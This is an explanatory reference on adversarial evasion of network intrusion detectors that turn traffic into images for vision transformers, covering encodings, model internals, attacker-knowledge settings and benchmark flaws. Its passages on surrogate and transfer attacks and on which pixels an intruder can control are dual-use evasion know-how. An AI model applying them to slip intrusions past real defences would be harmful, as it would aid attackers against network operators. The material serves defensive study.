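# Adversarial attacks on intrusion detectors that use vision transformers

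## Intrusion detection, learned detectors and adversarial examples

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer network, or a single computer, for signs of attack and alerts its operators. Some recent systems turn network traffic into small images and classify them with a vision transformer (ViT), a model that researchers first built for photographs. Small, well-chosen changes to an input can often make such a model misclassify it. An intruder who could make such changes to network traffic might get an attack past the detector. How realistic this is depends largely on what the intruder knows about the detector and whether the altered image still corresponds to traffic that a network would carry.

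### What a detector monitors

Data crosses a network in packets, short blocks of bytes. A packet's headers give the addresses of the sender and receiver and, usually, a port number that identifies the service (22 for remote login, 443 for encrypted web pages). The packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection make up a flow, which analysts often summarise as a row of statistics, such as how long the flow lasted and how many bytes went each way.

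*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies systems by what they monitor. A network-based system reads packets as they pass a point in the network, typically the boundary between an organisation and the internet. Network behaviour analysis looks for unusual traffic flows, such as the flood of connections in a denial-of-service attack. A host-based system runs on one machine and monitors events there. NIST retired a 2012 draft revision of the guide without finishing it, so the 2007 version is still current.

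*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) reports that network systems catch attacks early but struggle on very busy links, while host systems cope better with encrypted traffic and malicious insiders but use some of the machine's own resources. Detectors that classify traffic images are network systems because their images are made from packets and flows.

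### One port scan and three methods of detection

In a port scan, an attacker sends packets to a machine to learn which of its ports are open, often before an attack. *IDGraphs* (2025) distinguishes a vertical scan, which tries many ports on one machine, from a horizontal scan, which tries the same port on many machines; a block scan combines the two. Suppose an intruder has taken over an office computer and uses it to run a vertical scan, trying 1,000 ports on a file server.

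Signature matching compares traffic with patterns of known threats. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a malicious e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe". A signature for that name works until the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". A method that checks one packet at a time also misses the scan, because each packet is an ordinary request to open a connection. Snort, a widely used signature-based system, therefore has a separate module for scans. Roelker, Norton and Hewlett (2004) explain in *README.sfportscan* that a scanner does not know in advance which services exist, so most of its requests are refused, and refusals are rare in legitimate traffic. The module looks for an excess of refusals. A person still had to devise that rule, and a sufficiently slow scan can stay under whatever threshold the operator sets.

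Anomaly detection starts from a profile of normal behaviour and raises an alert when activity departs from it. If an office computer that normally contacts a handful of servers suddenly tries 1,000 ports, the detector can flag it without a prior description of the attack. But an administrator's monthly security check can look much the same and cause a false alarm. Cisco's *Portscan Detection* warns that a scan alone is not evidence of an attack, because legitimate users employ some of the same techniques. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) links anomaly detection's higher false-alarm rate to benign behaviour that changes over time. A profile that updates itself would follow such changes, but Scarfone and Mell point out that an attacker can then increase malicious activity so gradually that the profile comes to include it.

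In supervised classification, a training algorithm uses labelled examples of malicious and benign traffic to fit a boundary between them. The input is commonly a row of flow statistics. For example, *immUNITY* (2026), which describes a detection system for programmable network hardware, uses the destination port, the flow's duration, the total packet length in each direction and a few similar quantities. Scan flows are distinctive in these statistics. *immUNITY* analyses a 15-minute traffic trace from November 2024 in which 10.3 million scan flows contained 10.8 million packets, an average of just over one packet per flow.

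But a one-packet flow can also come from a mistyped address or a server that is down. The relation between many short flows from the same origin identifies the scan, and *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this relation cannot be detected by a model that classifies each flow separately. The usual remedy is to divide the traffic into time windows and count how many different addresses and ports each source contacted. The same work cites a 2018 comparison by Ring, Landes and Hotho, in which supervised methods detected scans better than an unsupervised statistical test but required labelled data, which are harder to obtain in a working network than in a laboratory. An image of a single flow cannot show the relation between flows either, so a better image classifier would not solve the problem.

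### Why learned detectors, and why image models

A learning-based intrusion detector, sometimes abbreviated IDLS, learns from data to tell malicious activity from normal activity. The term covers supervised classifiers and anomaly detectors that learn their profiles of normal activity.

One reason to use learned detectors is that signature-based detection takes a lot of manual work. *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) describes experts working out by hand what identifies each class of malicious traffic. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) adds that signature-based systems need continuous updating and get worse at catching new attacks without it. Another reason is encryption, which hides the content that many signatures match. *From Flows to Words* (2025) attributes the shift in practice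 towards packet counts, timing and connection set-up to encryption and privacy rules. Useful thresholds for dozens of these quantities in combination are hard to write by hand, so a learning algorithm is well suited to the task.

Practice has changed more slowly than research. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) finds that security operations centres still depend heavily on rules, which analysts can read and adjust to their own network. That study covers rules for host logs, but Campos describes the signature-based systems Snort and Suricata as still common on networks too. An attack that defeats a learned detector in a laboratory therefore would not necessarily defeat a typical organisation's defences.

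Image models came into intrusion detection through deep learning. Earlier learned detectors relied on features chosen by experts, but Ennaji and colleagues note that a deep neural network can learn descriptive features itself. Image classification is one of the fields where this ability has worked best. Packets are also easy to convert to images because a byte takes a value from 0 to 255, the same range as a pixel in an ordinary greyscale picture. A researcher can therefore lay out a packet as a grid and reuse an existing image model almost unchanged.

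The argument for using transformers in particular is that they can relate distant parts of an input. Kheddar (2024), in *Transformers and Large Language Models for Efficient Intrusion Detection Systems*, notes that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, perform worse as the sequence gets longer. A transformer uses an operation called self-attention to relate all parts of its input to one another at once. A ViT does this with image patches, the small squares it cuts a picture into.

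An intrusion detector that borrows an image model is also exposed to the many attacks already developed against image models. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, that images are well suited to attack because pixel values vary continuously, which lets attackers directly apply methods that follow a model's gradient (the direction in which small changes most increase its error).

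### Accuracy, recall and false alarms

Take an invented test of 100,000 flows, of which 1,000 are malicious.

| | Detector's verdict: malicious | Detector's verdict: benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious flows | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign flows | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, which here is (900 + 97,020) / 100,000, or 97.9%. Recall is the share of malicious flows that the detector catches, 900 / 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign flows that set off an alarm, 1,980 / 99,000, or 2%.

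Accuracy is the least informative of these figures when attacks are rare. A program that labelled every flow benign would be 99% accurate, better than the detector in the table, but would catch no attacks (a recall of zero). Campos gives the same warning about intrusion data generally. A low false positive rate can also be misleading. In the example, the detector flags only 2% of benign traffic, but this produces more than twice as many false alarms as true ones, so only 31% of alerts (the precision) point to an actual attack. Operators can usually adjust the detector to reduce one type of error while increasing the other, and Scarfone and Mell report that many organisations accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

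Results also depend on whether a detector is scored by flows or by packets. In the trace from the immUNITY work, scans made up 69.1% of flows but only 15.5% of packets, so a detector that found only scans would get two very different scores.

If an attacker disguises half of the 900 flows that the detector caught, recall falls from 90% to 45%. Accuracy falls only from 97.9% to 97.5%, which few readers of a results table would notice, and the false positive rate does not change. Many studies of attacks instead report an attack success rate, often the share of previously caught inputs that now escape detection, which would be 50% here. Definitions vary, and a success rate means little without the detector's original recall.

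### Adversarial examples, evasion and poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. If *x* is the original input and *δ* the alteration, or perturbation, the model receives *x* + *δ*. Studies normally limit the size of *δ* by a perturbation budget, *ε*, the largest change that the attack may make to any single input value:

|*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every value *i*.

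Values usually run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.03 lets each pixel of a greyscale image change by up to about 8 of its 256 levels. Some attacks use other limits, such as the number of values changed or the overall length of *δ*.

The budget comes from research on photographs, where a change counts as small if a person would overlook it. Nobody inspects a traffic image by eye, and a small change to its pixels may drastically change the traffic it represents. If a pixel holds the final byte of a port number, a shift of 8 levels turns port 22 into port 30, and the packet no longer goes to the remote login service. Researchers therefore separate feature space, the numbers that a model receives, from problem space, the real packets from which software extracts those numbers. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security classifiers, both of which found that attacks designed for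 continuous data such as images produced infeasible inputs when applied without modification. A value of *ε* measures how far an attack moved the numbers, but does not establish that any traffic corresponds to the result.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data or the model during training, so that the finished model is faulty. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against intrusion detection systems that automatically generated signatures for computer worms. Gradually corrupting a self-updating anomaly profile is also poisoning. Evasion, the subject of this reference, happens after the model is trained and in use. The attacker alters the input so that the model labels malicious activity as benign.

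Network defenders used the term "evasion" before they used detectors based on machine learning. Scarfone and Mell used it to mean changing the format or timing of malicious activity so that it looks different but has the same effect. For instance, an attacker might use an unusual text encoding that the target machine can decode but the monitoring system cannot. An adversarial attack on a detector must also preserve the effect of the malicious activity, since a disguised scan is useless if it no longer finds open ports. The difference is that the attacker computes the disguise from a model instead of relying on a known trick.

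### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge, and a draft successor that NIST (2026) released in November keeps knowledge as one of its headings.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. Few intruders would know this much, but researchers study the setting because it tests a detector against the worst case. The setting also covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

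At the other extreme, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure applies to online services that return a label or score to any customer. A network detector does not normally report its decisions to outsiders, so an intruder would have to infer them from whether connections stay open, and each attempt adds evidence to the defender's logs. The attacker can instead train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the unseen target, compute adversarial examples using full knowledge of the surrogate, and send them to the real detector. Researchers call it transfer when these examples also fool the real detector.

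Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may have similar training data and know which features the system extracts. For an image-based detector, knowing the features includes knowing how packets are converted into pixels. Definitions vary, however. Under NIST's definition, an attacker who trains a surrogate on the same public dataset as the target has grey-box knowledge. Ennaji and colleagues class surrogate attacks as black-box and use grey-box for partial access to the model's layers or parameters. Two studies that use the same label may therefore involve quite different attackers, so it is safer to go by the knowledge, data and access each attacker had.

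Little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues mention that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated an attack on a deep-learning detector of traffic that carries commands to malware, but this did not lead to attacks in the wild. They also describe a case study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

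### From packet to response

Campos divides detection into measurement, classification and response. An image-based detector has more steps. A sensor captures packets, software extracts features from them (raw bytes or flow statistics) and then arranges the features as an image, and the model classifies the image. The system may then alert an analyst, or it may respond automatically by cutting the connection, blocking the sender's address or reconfiguring a firewall. When the response is automatic, a false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

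A remote intruder normally controls only the packets they send. Those packets are converted into features and then into an image, so an attack computed on the image can hide an intrusion only if the intruder can produce packets that lead to the altered image. The following sections broadly follow the chain from packets through features, image, model and verdict to response.

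## How network traffic is turned into images

A detector that uses an image model needs a rule for turning traffic into a grid of pixels. Under most published rules, an image holds the statistics of a single flow, the raw bytes of a single flow's packets, or the statistics of many flows. The choice of rule determines what the model can learn from, how far someone could work back from an altered image to traffic, and how much of the image an outside sender can affect.

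### Statistics of a single flow

The simplest method arranges a flow's statistics in a square. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026) takes 76 statistics, scales each by its minimum and maximum, adds five zeros to reach 81 and reshapes the result into a 9 × 9 greyscale image. In *IoT Botnet Detection*, Wasswa, Lynar and Nanyonga (2025) also turn each flow into a one-channel image for a ViT, and they acknowledge that flow statistics have no inherent spatial pattern.

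De Rose, Andresini and colleagues (2024) use a more elaborate rule in *VINCENT*. To build their detector, also called VINCENT, they train a ViT on coloured traffic images and then use it to teach a smaller network. They first scale every numeric feature to between 0 and 1, and replace each categorical feature, such as the protocol, with a set of yes-or-no features, one for each possible value (one-hot encoding). Each feature gets one pixel in a square image. The side of the image is the smallest even number that is at least the square root of the number of features, so 122 features would need a 12 × 12 image with 22 pixels to spare. They put correlated features next to each other, using a mapping from an earlier detector by Andresini, Appice and colleagues, who had taken it from work on gene-expression data. Finally, De Rose and colleagues convert each feature's value into a colour.

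This image keeps every statistic to about seven decimal places of its range, but it cannot restore the packets' contents, order or individual timing, which the statistics had already discarded. Anyone who knows the layout and the range of each feature can decode the colours back into statistics, but not into one particular set of packets. For example, an average length of 500 bytes over ten packets could describe ten packets of 500 bytes, or five of 100 bytes and five of 900. Some other layouts lose even the statistics. In DeepInsight, a general method for turning tables into images, several features can land on the same pixel, and *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that the method then merges their values.

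A remote sender chooses the number and length of its packets and the pauses between them, so it has considerable influence over the pixels for outgoing traffic. The pixels for replies depend mostly on the other machine. Few pixels can be changed independently. For example, lengthening one packet raises the total number of bytes, the average packet length and perhaps the maximum, so the corresponding pixels change together. One-hot pixels are even more constrained, because each must be either black or white and a grey value has no meaning.

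### Equal pixel changes, unequal traffic changes

VINCENT's colour code treats a pixel as a single 24-bit number. The code multiplies the scaled feature by 2²⁴ − 1, or 16,777,215, and splits the result into three bytes, for red, green and blue:

value = 65,536 × red + 256 × green + blue

Teaching slides from ESSAI (2024), a European summer school on AI, work through the value 0.62. It becomes 10,401,873, which splits into red 158, green 184 and blue 81. Suppose that the feature is the duration of a flow and runs from 0 to 60 seconds, so that 0.62 stands for 37.2 seconds. An attack with a budget of about 0.03 may change each channel by 8 levels. What that does to the duration depends on the channel:

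| Channel | Steps per level | Effect of 8 levels, as a share of the range | Effect on a 60-second range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | 65,536 | 3.1% | 1.9 seconds |
| Green | 256 | 0.012% | 7 milliseconds |
| Blue | 1 | 0.00005% | 0.03 milliseconds |

A tiny change in traffic can also produce a large change in the image. If the feature rises by 0.0015% of its range, here less than a millisecond, blue runs through all 256 of its values. At red 158, green 255 and blue 255, a single step up gives red 159, green 0 and blue 0, so two channels jump across their whole scale while the duration barely changes. Ordinary variation in network delay could cause such a jump. A budget of 8 levels would rule it out, yet allow a shift of almost two seconds. The same pixel budget can therefore correspond to very different changes in traffic, so *ε* alone does not indicate how much an intruder would have to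 change.

Counts add another difficulty because they must be whole numbers. Suppose that another feature counts packets, from 0 to 1,000, so that the same colour stands for 620 packets. Adding or removing one packet changes the colour's value by 16,777 steps, which moves green by far more than the 8 levels the budget allows. The budget allows 4,912 other colours for this pixel, but they all decode to fractional numbers of packets, which no real flow can have.

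In a plain greyscale image, changing a pixel by 8 levels always changes the feature by about 3.1% of its range. Because ranges differ, that is 1.9 seconds for a duration with a 60-second range and about 2,000 ports for a port number.

A newer encoding, proposed in May 2026 by Mu, Yan and colleagues in *A Novel Byte-Level Flow-to-Image Encoding Method for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, has a wider spread than VINCENT's. It first expresses each continuous feature as a number of standard deviations from its average, then stores the result as the four bytes that a computer uses for a decimal number. ("Byte-level" refers to these bytes, not to the bytes of packets.) The bytes go into a 32 × 32 colour image, three to a pixel, along a path up the right-hand edge and back along the top. Category codes go in the middle row.

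In this format, the number 1.0 is stored as the bytes 0, 0, 128 and 63. Adding 8 to the first byte gives roughly 1.000001. Adding 8 to the last byte, which holds most of the exponent, gives 65,536. The same budget therefore allows a change of about a millionth of a standard deviation or of 65,535 standard deviations, depending on which byte is altered.

Mu and colleagues designed the encoding to be reversible, and it preserves numbers better than a scale of 256 grey levels. A little information is still lost, because their data preparation replaces missing values with the average and gives every unfamiliar category the same code. As with VINCENT, reversing the encoding recovers only the flow record. On UNSW-NB15, a widely used benchmark dataset, 37 continuous and 5 categorical features fill only about 52 of the 1,024 pixels, and the rest are black for every flow. An attack that spreads its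 changes over the whole image would therefore mostly alter pixels that no sender can influence.

### Raw packet bytes in rows

Byte images show the packets themselves instead of statistics about them. *Yet Another Traffic Classifier* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) presents YaTC, which has an encoder based on the ViT. YaTC separates traffic into flows and takes five consecutive packets from each. It removes the Ethernet headers, sets the port numbers to zero and replaces the IP addresses with random ones, to stop the model from relying on these fields. From each packet it keeps up to 80 bytes of headers and 240 bytes of payload (the content that the packet carries), cutting anything longer and filling gaps with zeros. These fixed sizes prevent one long packet from filling the whole image. Each row of the image holds 40 bytes, so a packet takes two header rows and six payload rows, and five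 packets make a 40 × 40 image.

A port scan produces mostly black images. If a probe has 40 bytes of headers and no payload, and the target never replies, at least 1,560 of the 1,600 pixels are black. YaTC also erases the port, so probes to 1,000 different ports look almost alike.

YaTC preserves details that flow statistics blur, such as the exact header fields of each packet. It discards every packet after the fifth, any payload bytes after a packet's first 240, and the real addresses and ports. It also lacks arrival times, because the capturing software records them separately from the packet's bytes. *Mean Masked Autoencoder with Flow-Mixing for Encrypted Traffic Classification* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also uses 320 bytes for each of a flow's first five packets, and separately computes 27 statistics, six of them about time. An intruder who changed only the pauses between packets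 would barely alter a YaTC image, but would change several pixels in an image of flow statistics.

Decoding looks easier here because each pixel is one byte, with no scaling to undo. Someone rebuilding the packets would still have to supply addresses, ports and any missing payload, and an altered image may not describe valid packets. For example, the first byte of an ordinary IPv4 header is 69, which encodes the protocol version (4) and the header's length (20 bytes). Raising that byte by 8 levels, to 77, changes the encoded length to 52 bytes, and the receiver would misread whatever follows. Lowering it by 8 levels, to 61, changes the version to 3, and the receiver would discard the packet. The same change to the time-to-live field, which limits how many routers a packet may pass through, is usually harmless.

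An intruder can directly influence only the packets it sends. In a typical TCP connection, the client asks to connect, the server agrees, the client confirms and then sends its first data in a separate packet, and the server acknowledges the data. If those are the five packets in the image, an intruder acting as the client sends the first, third and fourth, which fill 24 of the 40 rows. The other 16 rows show the server's replies, which the intruder can affect only indirectly. The intruder also can't freely set every pixel in its own rows. YaTC overwrites the addresses and ports, and the checksum (a number that lets the receiver detect damage) has to match the other bytes. If the traffic is encrypted, the sender can choose the message but cannot easily choose the resulting encrypted bytes.

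### Many flows in one image

The third family stacks flow records on top of one another. Yang and Shami (2022) do this for vehicle networks in *A Transfer Learning and Optimized CNN Based Intrusion Detection System*. They combine 27 consecutive records of 9 features into a 9 × 9 colour image for messages inside a car, and 60 consecutive records of 20 features into a 20 × 20 colour image for ordinary network traffic. An image is labelled normal only if every record in it is normal. Otherwise it takes the label of its most frequent attack, so a single malicious flow among 59 benign ones causes the whole image to be labelled as an attack.

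In *HiViT-IDS*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested a ViT detector of the same name on two datasets of traffic from connected devices. For one dataset, the detector turns 126 records of 42 features each into a 42 × 42 image. The first 42 records supply the red channel, the next 42 the green and the last 42 the blue. Each pixel therefore combines the same feature from three different flows, while in VINCENT all three colours of a pixel come from one number.

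A stacked image can reveal a port scan by showing how flows relate to each other. The scan would appear as a run of nearly identical rows. But the way HiViT-IDS groups records would be hard to reproduce on a live network. Zhou and colleagues grouped similar records before cutting the table into images, and they filed the images by class (for example, in a folder named "DoS"). A working detector does not know a record's class in advance and would have to take flows in the order they arrive.

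Those flows may come from several senders. In *Beyond Model Scaling*, Shah, Ikram and colleagues (2026) cut three datasets into windows of 32 consecutive flow records and measured how much of each window belonged to its largest communication session. The average was 19%, or about six records of 32, and in one dataset it was 5%. Their detectors read the windows as sequences, not images, but Yang and Shami also cut traffic into consecutive records. These percentages only roughly indicate the number of senders, because Shah and colleagues mostly defined a session by its pair of addresses, pair of ports and protocol, and a single scanner opens a new session for every port it tries.

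An intruder with one flow in Yang and Shami's 60-record image supplies 20 of its 1,200 values, or 1.7%, and can influence only some of those. A scanner that produces dozens of flows in a row supplies far more. The intruder cannot change another sender's rows but can move them, because one extra flow pushes every later record down a place and the last record into the next image. The order of the rows also depends on traffic that the intruder cannot see or predict, so the image may not have the arrangement the attack was computed for.

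Decoding a stacked image gives approximate flow records, again without their packets. Scaling causes some of the imprecision. Yang and Shami use quantile normalisation, which reshapes each feature's values into a bell curve before converting them to pixel levels. They do this because linear scaling would let a few extreme values squeeze most records into a narrow band. The same change in pixel level can therefore represent a small change in a feature where its values are common and a very large one where they are rare. Zhou and colleagues name the same technique but print a formula that resembles linear scaling, so it is unclear how to decode their images.

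HiViT-IDS also enlarges every image to 224 × 224 pixels, the size its ViT takes, which turns the 5,292 original values into 150,528. An attacker who changes the enlarged image pixel by pixel will almost always produce an image that no set of records could produce.

### Neighbouring pixels

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show neighbouring points on the same object. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports that a ViT's accuracy fell sharply when the same pairs of pixel positions were swapped in every training and test photograph. A table of flow statistics has no such order, since exchanging the columns of a table does not change what a row means, as *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) points out. Two features are neighbours in a traffic image because a designer, or a program the designer chose, put them there. One reasonable basis for the choice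 is correlation. Another is reading order, which merely reproduces the order of the columns in a file.

Packet bytes have a natural order in only one dimension. In YaTC's image, the pixel to the right is the next byte, while the pixel below is 40 bytes further on. A 2 × 2 image patch at the top left therefore joins the first two bytes of the IP header to bytes 41 and 42, where a typical TCP packet has optional settings or nothing. *NetMamba* (2024), which describes another traffic classifier, criticises square patches for grouping unrelated bytes in this way and cuts the bytes into one-dimensional strips instead. Cropping or enlarging a photograph during training leaves its subject recognisable, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the same operations would seriously damage the information in a byte image.

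The layout may matter less to accuracy than these objections suggest. In *Lightweight CNN-Based Wi-Fi Intrusion Detection Using 2D Traffic Representations*, Ahmad, Ahmad and Niyaz (2025) arranged the same 16 Wi-Fi features in five different ways and trained four small convolutional networks on each. Accuracy at separating attacks from normal traffic stayed between 99.2% and 99.9%. One layout stores only correlations between shifted copies of the features, so doubling every value would give the same image, yet the best network still reached 99.7% with it. However, these networks were not ViTs, and the task was easy enough that every layout scored above 99%, which makes it a weak test of whether layout matters.

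In the simplest of the five layouts, each row repeats the 16 features, shifted by one place. The image has 256 pixels but only 16 independent values, so a real change to one feature must alter 16 pixels by the same amount. An attack that changes pixels independently will almost always break that pattern.

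## How a vision transformer classifies traffic, and what it learns from benchmark data

A ViT takes a traffic image as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each class, such as benign, port scan or flood. The architecture is not specific to network traffic. De Rose and colleagues give the equations for VINCENT, and other ViT detectors follow the same steps with different sizes. The example here is the 12 × 12 colour image that VINCENT would make from 122 features.

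### From pixels to tokens

The model first cuts the image into square patches. A square image *m* pixels wide yields *n* = *m*²/*p*² patches that are *p* pixels wide. De Rose and colleagues tried *p* = 2 and *p* = 4 and found that *p* = 2 was slightly more accurate on both of their network datasets. With *p* = 2, the example image yields 144/4 = 36 patches. Each patch has 2 × 2 pixels in three colours, so the model can represent it as a row of 12 numbers, *x*.

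A linear projection turns each row into a token. The model multiplies *x* by a 12 × *D* matrix *E* to get a row of *D* numbers, each a weighted sum of the 12 pixel values. Training sets the weights, and all 36 image patches share them. The designer chooses *D*, which is 64 in HiViT-IDS.

The model then puts a class token, *c*, in front of the others. It corresponds to no part of the image and starts with the same learned values every time. Later layers use it to collect the information for the verdict. Finally, the model adds a position embedding to each token, a row of *D* learned numbers that depends only on the token's place. Without position embeddings, shuffling the image patches would not change the verdict, so the model could not tell a patch of timing features from a patch of packet counts with the same colours. The input to the first layer is therefore

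*Z*₀ = [*c*; *x*₁*E*; *x*₂*E*; …; *xₙE*] + *P*

The semicolons separate the rows of a table of tokens, and *P* is the table of position embeddings. Both tables have *n* + 1 rows, which is 37 here.

### Self-attention and the verdict

In self-attention, every token takes a weighted average of information from all tokens. The model multiplies the token table *Z* by three learned matrices to get three new tables: queries *Q*, keys *K* and values *V*. It then computes

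softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and each key, and *K*ᵀ is *K* with its rows and columns exchanged. The product *QK*ᵀ is a 37 × 37 table of scores. The score in row *i* and column *j* multiplies the query of token *i* by the key of token *j*, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A high score means that token *j* will contribute a lot to token *i*. Sums of more terms tend to be larger, and dividing by √*d* compensates for that. The softmax turns each row of scores *s* into positive weights that add up to 1:

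weight *j* = exp(*sⱼ*) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)

Suppose there are three tokens, *d* is 4, and one token's scores are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for that token is 0.67 times the first value row, plus 0.24 times the second, plus 0.09 times the third. Because the weights depend on the image, an attacker who changes pixels can also change the weights.

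A ViT runs several of these operations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. The combined operation, MSA, forms one half of a block. The other half is a small neural network, MLP, that processes each token separately:

*Z*′ = MSA(LN(*Z*)) + *Z*

*Z*ₙₑₓₜ = MLP(LN(*Z*′)) + *Z*′

LN, or layer normalisation, rescales each token to a standard range. Adding *Z* and *Z*′ back in lets each half compute only a correction to its input. VINCENT's ViT stacks four such blocks.

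After the last block, a classification head (another small network) turns the class token into one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Training repeatedly adjusts *E*, *P* and all the other weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the model gave the correct class.

### Very different models under one name

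Published detectors vary so much in size that the label "ViT" is a poor guide to how much a model relies on self-attention. Zhou and colleagues gave HiViT-IDS a single transformer block with two attention heads. They list 256 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which cover a 128 × 128 image, so the model apparently shrinks the enlarged 224 × 224 image before dividing it into patches.

*DDoSViT* (Ali, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of denial-of-service attacks on connected devices. The detector packs 138 flow records of 46 features each into a 46 × 46 colour image, then cuts the image into four patches. Each patch holds 1,587 numbers, which the linear projection reduces to a token of 4 numbers. The eight blocks that follow therefore work with 16 numbers from 138 records. If the software fills the image in the usual order, each row of pixels contains three records, and the border between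 patches splits the second record in half.

*Transformer Tokenization Strategies for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) argues that, because flow statistics have no natural order, treating each feature as a token makes the model relate unrelated features. On the CICIDS2017 benchmark, a transformer with one token for each of 78 features reached 57.09% accuracy, while one that put the whole flow into a single token reached 94.52%. With a single token, the softmax has only one score and always returns a weight of 1, so self-attention has no other tokens to relate it to.

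That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The better model also had an extra block and more heads, and it treated rare classes differently. The study attributes 15.05 points to changes that stabilised training. About 80% of the flows were benign, so labelling every flow benign would have beaten the weaker model by more than 20 points. Still, the result is some reason to doubt that self-attention between features is what makes transformer detectors accurate. A ViT falls between the two designs, since each token holds a few features or a few records.

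### Accuracy on unaltered traffic

The table gives each detector's accuracy on clean data, meaning test images that no attacker has altered.

| Detector | Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| VINCENT | NSL-KDD | 5 | 82.9% | ViT alone 76.0%, convolutional network alone 76.7%, best earlier method 82.8% |
| VINCENT | UNSW-NB15 | 10 | 78.4% | ViT alone 67.7%, convolutional network alone 65.0%, best earlier method 76.3% |
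| HiViT-IDS | ToN-IoT | Normal traffic and several attack types | 99.70% | Convolutional network 99.40%, best earlier method 100% |
| HiViT-IDS | Edge-IIoTset | Normal traffic and 14 attack types | 100% | Best convolutional network 99.40%, best earlier method 100% |
| DDoSViT | CICIoT2023 and CICIoMT2024 | 23 denial-of-service variants | 99.50% | 97.2% for a network cited from earlier work |

VINCENT was given the hardest test, which may be why it looks like the weakest detector. The NSL-KDD test set contains kinds of intrusion that are missing from the training set. De Rose and colleagues found that the mean squared distance between images and the average image of their class was 3.6 times as large in the test set as in the training set. Rare classes were also difficult. On UNSW-NB15, neither VINCENT nor any of the simpler versions built for comparison correctly identified any "Analysis"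 attacks.

VINCENT is also not a ViT when deployed. De Rose and colleagues use a small convolutional network, which slides filters over an image to detect local patterns, and train it as the student of a ViT teacher through knowledge distillation. The teacher's self-attention yields a map of which parts of each image influenced its classification. The student trains on images multiplied by this map, with the goal of predicting the correct labels and producing probabilities close to the teacher's. On NSL-KDD, most of the gain came from the map, since distillation with unweighted images reached only 77.1%. On UNSW-NB15, distillation already reached 76.5% without the map. The ViT on its own was no better than the convolutional network on NSL-KDD, and less than three points better on UNSW-NB15. An attack on the deployed VINCENT therefore tests a convolutional network and would not show how a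 ViT responds.

HiViT-IDS got its near-perfect scores on a small test set. At 126 records per image, the 197,043 records of ToN-IoT make about 1,560 images, and Zhou and colleagues tested on a fifth of them. The percentages they report for HiViT-IDS and six convolutional networks are all consistent with a test set of 332 images. If so, HiViT-IDS made one mistake, the plain convolutional network two and the weakest model five. One mistake in 332 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%, so the ranking could easily change with another sample. The training times differ more clearly, at 53 seconds for HiViT-IDS and 193 for the plain network.

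DDoSViT, like HiViT-IDS, builds each image from records that share a label, which makes the task easier still. If a classifier could tell malicious from benign records only 60% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 126 records of the same class would be right about 99% of the time. A model can therefore classify these images accurately but single flows poorly.

Ali and colleagues also enlarged their rare classes before dividing the data at random into training, validation and test images. They used SMOTE, a method that invents a record by picking a point between a real record and one of its near neighbours:

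new record = original + *λ* × (neighbour − original), with *λ* a random number from 0 to 1

Synthetic records generated from the same original can then appear in both training and test images, so the model is no longer tested only on unseen traffic. The baselines are also of limited use for comparison, because at least some are figures that Ali and colleagues quote from studies of other data, such as 96.28% for a system called LEDEM.

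Recall for malicious traffic as a whole would be a better starting point for judging evasion than accuracy over many attack types. Accuracy penalizes a detector equally for mistaking one kind of flood for another, which still raises an alarm, and for labelling a flood benign, which raises none.

### What the models used to recognise traffic

A model can score well on a benchmark through shortcut learning, in which it relies on a feature that happens to predict the label in that dataset but has no lasting connection with the class. Scores can also be misleading because of data leakage, in which the model has information during testing that it would not have in use, for example because packets from one connection appear in both the training and test sets.

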